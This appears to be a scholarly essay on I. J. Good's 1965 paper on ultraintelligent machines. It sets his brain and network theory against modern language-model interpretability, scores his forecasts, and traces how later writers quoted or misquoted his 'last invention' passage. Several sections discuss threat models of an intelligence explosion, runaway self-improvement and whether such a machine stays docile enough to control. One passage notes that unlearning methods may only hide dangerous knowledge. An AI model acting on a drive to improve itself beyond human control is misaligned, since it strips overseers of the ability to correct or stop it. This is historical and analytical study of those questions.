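Language models are trained on more text than any human teacher could speak. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A teacher who talked at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 400,000 years to say that much. The models learned by predicting each token of existing text. The text supplied the right answers, so nobody had to reward or correct them.

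Something like Good's teacher appears after a model has learned from text, when developers have people compare its answers and use reinforcement to make the preferred kind more likely. They also reinforce correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. So Good was partly right about reinforcement, but it came after most of the learning he had expected it to produce.

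He also expected the brain's anatomy to guide the design. He suspected that the cortex is thin for some good reason, and warned that designers would have to guess which features of the brain were useful and which were merely biochemical. This approach had some success with vision. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network with layers modelled on the visual cortex, and later image-recognition networks developed the idea. The transformer's design draws much less on anatomy. Its inventors wanted a network that could process all the words of a passage at once and so make full use of parallel chips.

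Good was so impressed by what babies learn first that he expected building a machine with the intelligence of an ape to be most of the struggle. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Both were right that the skills people take for granted are hard to build. But Good assumed that a machine would need these skills before it could handle language and science, and language models learned to write essays and prove theorems without first learning to handle physical objects.

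Good's best defence is that the models didn't start from nothing. They learned from text written by people who already had an ape's grasp of the physical world, and a good deal more, from evolution and childhood. The models were therefore spared the harder task of developing that understanding from scratch. This explains why the shortcut worked, but Good didn't foresee the shortcut.

### Whether each neuron serves many circuits

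Each neuron in Good's network would belong to many circuits, and each circuit could work without it. His analogy with randomly punched cards implies that each neuron would help represent about a thousand unrelated words.

Until recently, research on artificial networks seemed to support Good. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have too few neurons for all the concepts they learn, so they use the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

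In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and estimates that in one open language model about 90 per cent of these outputs have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Outputs that seem to mix several ideas often grew from a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

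Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reached a similar conclusion with more detailed tests on another model. They traced what makes each neuron fire and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some combined unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested something closer to Good's claim. When a neuron in a transformer fires, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream, a running list that later layers read. The two Anthropic researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron can still help with many facts. They describe one that makes the word "John" more likely both when the subject is the password-cracking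 program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, so the neuron has one function but belongs to at least two circuits.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. That could be because no small group of neurons holds it, though the methods may have failed for other reasons.

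Good was right that circuits share neurons and seldom depend on any single one. His punched-card analogy fails because the sharing isn't random. A hole in a card might stand for unrelated things such as "Enigma", "ferry" and "Thursday", whereas the "John" neuron is used for facts that all involve the name John.

The analogy may fit the residual stream better. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers pack extra concepts into the stream but not into the neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than thousands of nearly perpendicular directions. Each concept can therefore have its own direction, spread over many of the stream's numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts, like a position on Good's cards. Linsefors argues that doing the same with the neurons would create too much interference.

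Good thought it wasteful to leave most of a machine idle, but in his own theory only about a fifteenth of the cortex was active at a time. In the new research, Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the other groups idle. Within the chosen experts, the researchers switched off all but the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons for each token, and the model's error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

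inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that most needed a larger share. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, although the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If the share kept falling at that rate, a network with five billion neurons would need about 6 per cent, very close to Good's fifteenth. But this extends a trend in one family of models to a network nearly 4,000 times larger than any of them, so the match may mean nothing. Idle neurons also cost less than Good supposed. A group that sits out still takes up memory, but it uses no computing time.

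### The forecast for the year 2000

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist by the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. How badly wrong depends on the probability he had in mind, since "more probable than not" could mean 60 per cent or 90 per cent. He told Banks that in 1951 he had proposed paying forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, which encourages honesty. If a probability of 0.5 scores zero, a forecaster who gave 60 per cent to an event that didn't happen loses about one deciban, because they gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent loses about seven.

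Good was more confident about hardware and did worse. He said that by 1980 large computers would "surely" send a billion pulses a second. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million cycles a second, and ordinary processors didn't reach a billion until 2000. If "surely" meant 95 per cent, he lost ten decibans on this forecast. The delay also helps explain why his other forecast failed, though faster computers alone would not have given him a working method for training a large network.

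By late 2026, AI had met Good's standard in at least one field, mathematics, where it far surpassed every human being. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic problem in logic takes exponentially long to solve. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

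This was not just fast searching. By July an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Counterexamples also made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human ones, according to djbinder's analysis of the 300 most-discussed problems.

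The evidence is less one-sided in other fields. METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

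Some of the mathematical results came from unreleased models, so tests of public models understate what exists. Even so, these results don't amount to an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, which would have to far surpass the cleverest person at everything, not just match skilled people. His forecast was wrong by at least a quarter of a century. But the length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. If that continued, models would reach tasks of about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

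### Machines that improve machines

Good's other forecast, that machines would design better machines, has begun to come true. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

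In the 1965 paper, the process starts with a machine that is already better than any human designer. In practice it started earlier, with models that do part of the work alongside people. The work that people still do then limits the speed-up. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only ten times as fast. If AI in effect removed half the work, research would go twice as fast. Experiments also need chips, so testing even a brilliant idea for a better model may have to wait until chips are available.

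METR's results show that AI is speeding up its own development, but not whether the speed-up will keep growing. If the length of task goes on doubling every 3.6 months, progress will be extremely fast but steady. If better models shorten the wait for the next ones, the doublings will come closer together. Suppose that each took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings would then be less than

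$$\frac{3.6}{1-0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

and progress would continue to accelerate until something else, such as the supply of chips or electricity, held it back.

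## What later writers quoted and what they left out

Most people who know Good's idea of machines improving machines know it from a quotation. For decades, writers on AI have quoted the last-invention passage, which is 89 words long, excluding some references in the middle. Few quoted all of it, and fewer still went on to the rest of the paper.

### Seven versions of the passage

Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which popularized "singularity" as a name for the point at which machines outthink people. Barrat used the passage in *Our Final Invention*, and Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers treats Good's passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion, restates it as numbered premises, and defends them.

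Other writers quote the famous passage but reach different conclusions. The AI researcher Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives several reasons to doubt that machines will improve themselves at a runaway pace. Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, uses the passage to introduce the "legal singularity", an imagined time when data and computing have removed all uncertainty about the law. The statistician Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that recent progress in AI comes from researchers who share data and code and compete on common tests, and that talk of a singularity hides this.

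The table covers the part of each text that introduces Good's paper. A silent full stop means that the writer ended Good's sentence at a comma without adding an ellipsis.

| Writer | Opening sentence | Proviso | Remark on science fiction | Twentieth-century forecast | Neural network or brain theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Cut | Kept | Cut | Kept, with a silent full stop | Cut |
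| Chalmers, 2010 | Cut | Cut, with a silent full stop | Cut | Paraphrased | Cut |
| Barrat, 2013 | Kept | Kept | Cut | Cut | Only as background to the paper |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Cut | Kept | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Walsh, 2016 | Cut | Cut, with a silent full stop | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Eliot, 2020 | Kept | Cut, with a silent full stop | Cut | Cut | Only a paragraph on parallel working |
| Donoho, 2023 | Cut | Cut, with a silent full stop | Cut | Cut | Cut |

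Barrat wrote that writers almost always leave out the opening sentence and the proviso. He is about right on the opening sentence, but three of these seven writers keep the proviso. Barrat first prints the passage with an ellipsis in place of the proviso, so that he can restore and emphasise the missing words a little later.

Every version also drops Good's references to three of his earlier writings. Leaving references out of a quotation is common and usually harmless, but here it hid Good's earlier work on a distinction that Walsh later used against the idea of a singularity. Walsh argues that supporters of a singularity confuse getting better at a task with getting better at learning, and he considers this one of the strongest arguments against it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, for example, but people had made the improvements to deep learning itself. Good had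 drawn this distinction, as "type II learning", in his 1959 report, the second of the three references. The report wouldn't have answered Walsh, but readers would have seen that Good had considered the problem.

None of the writers in the table quotes Good's remark that it is curious that people so seldom make his point outside science fiction. Without that remark and the references, the idea seems to have originated in 1965. Chalmers partly makes up for this by naming a forerunner, John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution". He also allows that a "defeater", such as a war or a lack of motivation to build better machines, might prevent the explosion. The paragraph after Good's remark discusses a story Chalmers could have used as an example, in which a machine lacks that motivation because it fears for its job.

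Vinge is the only one of the seven who published before the end of the twentieth century, and the only one who quotes Good's forecast that the machine would be built by then. He ends the quotation before Good's reason, that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion, but he has just quoted Good on the explosion, so little is lost. Chalmers, writing after the century ended, reports the forecast briefly in a list of four predictions. The other five omit it, perhaps because a failed date makes an argument look bad even if the argument doesn't depend on the date. Critics have a motive to include it for the same reason, and SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an anonymous web page about failed predictions, quotes the forecast and none of the argument.

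### With and without the proviso

The proviso is only 16 words long. Eliot quoted 126 words from Good on whether the machine would need many parts working at once, so lack of space can't explain leaving out the proviso.

Without the proviso, Good seems to promise that people need never invent anything else, whatever the machine is like. The cut also removes the passage's only mention of control.

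The omission matters most in Eliot's version, which says that Good urged people to build the machine "rather than emphasizing the dangers" and then quotes the passage without the clause that acknowledges a danger. Eliot's description is defensible, since one clause is hardly an emphasis, but readers can't judge that for themselves without seeing the clause.

Leaving out the proviso can also make Good sound more ominous than he was. Someone who already fears such machines may take "last invention" to mean that nobody will be left to make another. The proviso makes that reading difficult because it describes people who are still alive and in control.

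Leaving out the proviso is defensible. The proviso qualifies only the claim about inventions, and most of these writers were interested in the intelligence explosion. Good himself left it out when he restated the claim about inventions in his conclusions. Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible dangers, and Walsh quotes a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, so their readers learn of the risk anyway. Ending the shortened quotation with a full stop and no ellipsis also follows a common convention: *The Chicago Manual of Style*, a standard American guide, doesn't normally require an ellipsis when a quotation stops partway through a sentence, as long as the quoted words are grammatically complete.

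A writer who wants to quote only the intelligence explosion can fairly stop at "left far behind", where Good's sentence ends. Chalmers, Walsh, Eliot and Donoho all went on to quote the next sentence's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", but left out its condition, "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it ...". None of them used an ellipsis to show that the sentence continued.

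### How the paper reached its readers

For more than thirty years, anyone who wanted to read the whole paper generally needed a library that held the 1965 volume. The book collected surveys for computer specialists, including a chapter on number systems and arithmetic, so a psychologist interested in memory had little reason to open it.

In September 1999 Robert J. Bradbury made a web transcription of Good's whole paper, including its brain theory. Bradbury was a futurist best known for the "Matrioshka brain", an imagined computer built in shells around a star. He was probably the Robert Bradbury whom Kurzweil (2005) thanks in *The Singularity Is Near* as a member of the book's research team, so he seems to have belonged to the circle that was popularising the singularity.

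The transcription has mistakes in its wording as well as its numbers. One sentence begins "°s of meaning exist", presumably because a search-and-replace turned "Degree" into a symbol. Another copy of the paper is on the website of Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.

Virginia Tech's statistics department issued its own version of the paper in March 2005, when Good was 88, as Technical Report 05-3, and the university's online archive added it in 2019. The catalogue entry lists the report as a three-page reprint from *Advances in Computers*, though the original has 58 pages. The entry doesn't specify which pages were reprinted, but its abstract is the opening of the paper, so the report may be an extract from the beginning. If so, it would cover pages 31 to 33, which include the opening sentence and the last-invention passage but almost none of the theory. The page count could also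 be a cataloguing mistake.

Unlike writers who quote the famous passage, some bibliographies attach an abstract to Good's paper that omits the intelligence explosion. The abstract includes the definition of the machine and the step to better machines, followed by the human brain and the subassembly theory. A reader who found the paper this way would expect a work on memory and meaning, which it mostly is.

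Lack of access can explain some of the neglect before 1999, but little of it afterwards. Chalmers, Walsh, Eliot and Donoho all cut the proviso, though they could have read the whole paper for free. Vinge kept the proviso, though he wrote when the paper was much harder to get.

### Signs of copying

Some people quote Good second-hand. A course page at Roanoke College in Virginia gives two of his sentences and credits them to Barrat's book. It replaces Good's proviso with an ellipsis, then quotes Barrat's paraphrase of it. Donoho introduces the passage by saying that Kurzweil was "yielding priority" to Good. This suggests that Donoho found it through Kurzweil, although Donoho also cites the original.

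Copying is harder to detect when nobody admits to it. Scholars who trace the descent of old manuscripts look for shared mistakes, because two scribes can agree on a correct word by copying the same original accurately. An unusual mistake in both copies is much better evidence that one came from the other or both came from a third.

Vinge's essay contains such a mistake, "any any man" where Good wrote "any man". The doubled word also appears in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a copy of the essay on a website about magnetic resonance imaging. The two copies number their references differently, so they seem to come from different versions of the essay. The mistake was probably in Vinge's own text, and people who reproduced the essay passed it on. None of the later writers in the table repeats the mistake. They may have taken the passage from another source, or they may have copied it from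 Vinge and corrected the obvious error.

Good's weight of evidence can measure how much these clues differ in value. If half of all writers working from the original would end the quotation at the comma before the proviso, and everyone copying a shortened version would keep its full stop, a shared full stop would favour copying by a factor of only 2, or 3 decibans. If an independent writer would double the word "any" in that place once in 10,000 times, and half of all copyists would leave the mistake in, a shared "any any" would favour copying by a factor of 5,000, or 37 decibans.

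The four quotations that replace the comma with a full stop, without marking the omission, are therefore weak evidence that the writers copied an already shortened version. The comma is a natural place to stop, since the words before it make a complete and memorable sentence. Howard Campaigne also left out the condition when he paraphrased Good in 1964, before the paper was in print, so he can't have copied a shortened quotation of the published paper.

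A slightly better clue is that Walsh and Eliot both drop the quotation marks Good put around "intelligence explosion". Those marks are easy to lose because both writers enclose the whole passage in quotation marks of their own. But Eliot keeps the inner marks around "redundancy" when quoting Good on parallel working. Eliot also cites Walsh's article.

If one independent writer in five would omit the marks, and anyone copying Walsh's version certainly would, then the missing marks and the full stop together multiply the odds of copying by about 10. The chance that Eliot took the passage from Walsh would then rise from, say, 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. Either way, Eliot had clearly seen more of the paper than Walsh quotes.

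Bradbury's transcription has several distinctive mistakes that would identify it as the source of any quotation that repeated them, but none of the seven writers quotes the parts of the paper that contain them.

### Why the rest of the paper dropped out

The passage is easy to quote on its own because a reader needs no mathematics or neurology to follow it, and it goes from a definition to the end of human intellectual supremacy in two sentences. Donoho, who doesn't accept the idea, still calls Good's wording "charismatic and compelling". These qualities are a good explanation of why people quote the passage, but they don't explain why writers who had the whole paper quoted so little else.

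Parts of the brain theory, such as Penfield's control region, looked dated by the time Vinge was writing. But the retrieval section had aged well, since probabilistic ranking was one of the most successful approaches to searching text in the 1990s. Later writers ignored that section too, so datedness can only partly explain what they left out.

Changing fashions in AI may also help explain why later writers left out Good's neural network. Interest in neural networks fell after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple perceptrons, and revived in the mid-1980s. If fashion were the main cause, writers should have rediscovered Good's network once deep learning succeeded, but Walsh and Donoho both discuss deep learning without mentioning that Good expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. Barrat writes that Good was "more right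 than he knew" about neural networks, but his account of Good's interest in them draws on the Banks interview, not the theory in the paper.

The same few sentences keep turning up because writers copy them from earlier quotations, and an omission can persist after the reason for it no longer applies. A lecturer who takes the passage from Barrat, or a writer who finds it in Kurzweil, may never see the paper's other 57 pages. Copying does not explain why the first people to quote the paper chose those sentences.

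Later writers seem to have left out most of the paper because they had a different question from Good's. They wanted to know what would happen once a machine surpassed people, which Good deals with on page 33. Most of the paper is about how to build the machine. Chalmers observes that discussion of the singularity took place largely outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. Few people there needed a theory of cell assemblies. The psychologists and retrieval researchers who might have needed one were reading other things, and the published title, unlike that of Good's 1963 draft, didn't indicate that the paper contained a theory of the brain.

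The exceptions fit this explanation. Eliot quotes the paragraph on parallel working when discussing what such a machine might need. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* collects striking lines for their own sake. It keeps the opening sentence and replaces the proviso with a full stop, without marking the omission, but it also includes his comparison of human imagination with a machine's speed and accuracy. A companion page, organism.earth's *Irving John Good*, quotes his argument that the brain represents meanings for economy.

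All seven writers in the table quote the last-invention passage, so they probably cared more about the intelligence explosion than about Good's account of the brain. The table can't show how many psychologists or engineers read and used the rest of the paper.

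## Claims about the paper that its text does not support

Some writers have credited Good with words, arguments and predictions that aren't in his 1965 paper.

### A false quotation and an answered objection

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that warnings about superintelligence distract people from present harms, such as surveillance and the concentration of economic power. He cites page 33 of Good's paper for the idea that a runaway process would end in intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects". Those words don't appear anywhere in the paper. The nearest phrases are in the last-invention passage, where Good defines the machine as one that can "far surpass" everyone's intellectual activities and says human intelligence would be "left far behind". El Louadi, or a source he used, probably paraphrased these phrases, and somebody then added the quotation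 marks.

The phrase would be a tolerable paraphrase of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but El Louadi uses it to describe where the intelligence explosion ends. In Good's argument, the machine already far surpasses people before it designs anything, and the explosion follows.

El Louadi's main objection is that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in sixty years. Good predicted one only after somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. If nobody has built one, the lack of an explosion is not evidence against that prediction. The sixty years do count against his forecast that the machine would probably exist by 2000.

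El Louadi considers a similar defence, that AI has yet to reach some critical threshold. He replies that performance has improved smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, while computing power and data have grown more than a millionfold. But people made most of those improvements, so the record is a poor guide to what happens when machines make them. Some of El Louadi's evidence is also out of date, given METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic.

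McBride (2017), in *Scientists in silico?*, gives the impression that Bowden was replying to Good, although Good's paper itself reports Bowden's remark and answers it. McBride quotes the last-invention passage as far as the proviso, then offers Bowden's remark that it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method as "perhaps the best argument against" anyone ever producing such a machine. He almost certainly took the remark from Good's paper, since his wording is the same as Good's report of the broadcast and he gives no other source. In the paper, Good responds to the remark immediately, commenting that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the intelligence explosion.

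Bowden's remark isn't directly about a machine far cleverer than people, but McBride may have been thinking of the route to one. If the first step is a machine of ordinary human intelligence and nobody will pay for that, nobody will get further. Good's answer also applies to this version of the argument, because anyone who foresaw the intelligence explosion would have a reason to pay for the first step.

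McBride may not have meant the remark very seriously. He ends his article with a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and he also argues that people will eventually build a machine with general intelligence if one is possible in principle. But leaving out Good's answer still gives readers the wrong idea of the paper. Barrat prints both the remark and the answer.

### How fast the explosion would be

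After quoting the last-invention passage, Donoho comments that Good "seems to anticipate hard takeoff". Donoho credits the idea of a hard takeoff to Eliezer Yudkowsky and describes it as machine intelligence expanding its own powers "hyper-exponentially". El Louadi goes further, plotting AI's progress beside much steeper curves that his caption attributes to predictions by Good and Bostrom.

Good's paper doesn't give enough information to draw such a curve. The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long each takes to design and build, and Good gives no figure for either. If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last, ability grows exponentially whether a generation takes a week or five years, but 50 generations would take about a year in the first case and 250 years in the second. Growth would be hyper-exponential only if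 the improvements also got larger or the generations got shorter, and Good doesn't say how either would change.

Good's wording does not clearly predict a hard takeoff. The word "explosion" does suggest speed, but people in the 1960s also worried about a "population explosion", in which the world's population took nearly forty years to double. The phrase "left far behind" describes a distance, not a time. Good also says that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition".

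Donoho's claim is more accurate about Good's views than about the paper. Good expected a very short transition in his 1959 report, but he didn't repeat this in 1965. Donoho also wrote "seems to", which is a reasonable hedge for an inference from one word, while El Louadi's caption has no such hedge.

### Machines that rewrite their own software

A writer in Scientific American summarizes Good's idea as the claim that "any system that was sufficiently intelligent to rewrite itself" would create a series of ever smarter versions. The article then turns to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, programs that can write software for an hour or more without help. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* links Good to self-rewriting programs less directly. It describes machines "reprogramming their own code" and then credits Good as the first to point out what might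 happen when machines start to boost their own intelligence.

Good doesn't mention a program that rewrites itself. In the last-invention passage, one machine designs another. In his reply to a science fiction story, a single machine improves itself "by acquiring new equipment". Self-rewriting would also poorly describe the machine he had in mind, because most of its intelligence would lie in a neural network, not in programs.

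The first article also sets a lower threshold than Good's 1965 definition. Its system only has to be clever enough to rewrite itself, which is closer to his 1959 version of the argument.

A machine can change its own software in seconds and may not need anyone's help. To get new equipment, it needs people to make, pay for and install the parts, and any of them could notice what was happening and refuse. A reader who thinks Good was describing software will therefore imagine an intelligence explosion that is faster and harder to stop than his words imply.

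Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates these possibilities into three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves the software used to develop AI. In the second, it designs better chips, and in the third, it helps to produce more of them. Good's phrase about new equipment fits the two loops that involve chips, while designing "even better machines" could include all three. Much of the work of designing a better AI system is now writing software, so the magazine's version is a sensible way to apply Good's argument today, but it is a mistake to present it as what he wrote. Barrat paraphrases him more accurately, saying that the first machine would set off the explosion as it "repeatedly self-improved, or simply made smarter machines".

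### The word "singularity"

History of Information has a page headed "Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity". The text under the heading is worded more carefully, crediting the paper with the concept "later known as" the technological singularity. The word "singularity" doesn't occur in the paper, and Barrat states that Good never used it.

The word "singularity" was already in print, with a different meaning. McBride traces it to a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The phrase comes from Ulam's summary of the conversation, though Donoho prints a version of it as von Neumann's own words. Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, points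 out that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. He credits Good with recognising some of the implications of superhuman intelligence, which is a safer claim than the one in the History of Information heading.

Whether Good originated the concept of the singularity depends on what the word means. If it means an intelligence explosion, he has a strong claim, though he had made the argument by 1959, and Turing and McCulloch had published parts of it before that. If it means a general acceleration of technology, the idea isn't in his paper. The word can also mean a point beyond which nobody can foresee what will happen, and Good comes closer to this idea than people usually notice. He predicts that the machine will transform society "in an unimaginable way". He also says that ultraintelligent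 machines will design the later machines, and asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But these remarks are more than forty pages apart, and he doesn't develop them into a theory of what people can and can't predict.

### A warning or a call to build

Barrat writes that Good regarded the invention of smarter-than-human machines as an "inescapable and beneficial milestone". Neither adjective quite fits the 1965 paper. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the century, which is a much weaker claim than "inescapable". His word "unquestionably" applies only to what happens once the machine exists, so the explosion he expected could be no more likely to start by 2000 than the machine was to exist by then. He also doubted that anybody would provide enough money. And he told people that their survival depended on building the machine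 early, which would have had little point if it was bound to arrive in time anyway.

As for "beneficial", Good hoped the machine would be enormously valuable but said it was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative. Barrat knows this, because he later says Good was "acutely aware" that such machines "could blow up in our faces". Barrat had long grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, and his phrase probably reflects that earlier impression, which he then corrects. "Probable and, he hoped, beneficial" would have been accurate. By 1998 Good did think the machines' takeover was inescapable, but he no longer expected it to be beneficial.

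There is a reasonable case for reading the paper as a warning. Within about two pages, Good mentions human redundancy, fear of the machines and the need for them to be docile. The matters he calls "very real and urgent" include dangers as well as benefits. Much later, he admits that the experiments needed to test his brain theory will be expensive, "but the reward or punishment will be great". This may be a pun, since he has just explained that the machine would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, but he didn't have to mention punishment.

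The case for reading the paper as a call to build the machine is much stronger. Good opens by saying that human survival depends on it. Even if this is a statement of fact and not an appeal, it implies that he cares whether anyone tries to build the machine. He then argues that even a tiny chance of success would justify spending a large sum. He predicts that what people and computers achieve together by about 1980 will encourage "large grants for further development", and he spends most of the remaining pages on how the machine might work.

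Good asks for theorems about assemblies, experiments on artificial networks and better estimates of probabilities, all of which would help somebody build an ultraintelligent machine. He doesn't propose any research on how to make the machine docile or how to check that it is.

Good could have speculated in 1965 about the machine's docility and how to control it, even though nobody knew how to build it. He speculated about other things at that stage, including how many inhibitory synapses each neuron should have and whether the machine would benefit from rest.

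Good doesn't tell people what to avoid or what to do before building the machine, as a writer who mainly wanted to warn them usually would. His proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it isn't a condition for building it, and he never suggests waiting until people know how to meet it. His only advice about timing is that the machine be built "early".

In the paper, Good calls for building an ultraintelligent machine and briefly acknowledges that the result might be terrible. Readers can fairly cite it as evidence that he recognised the problem of control when he published his best-known statement of the intelligence explosion, but not as evidence that he wanted people to slow down. His clearer warnings are in other writings, especially the 1959 report, which raises the possibility of extermination.
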